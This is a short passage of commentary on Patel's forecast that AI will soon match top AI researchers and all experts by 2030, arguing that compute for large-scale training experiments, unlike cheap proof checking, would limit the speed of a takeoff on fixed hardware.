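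Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030. The comparison with mathematics is good evidence that AI can do a great deal of research before its judgement matches people's, but weaker evidence about how fast that research will go. Checking a proof takes little compute, but testing whether a new training method works at full scale may require a large experiment, and compute for those experiments would be the scarcest resource in a takeoff on fixed hardware.
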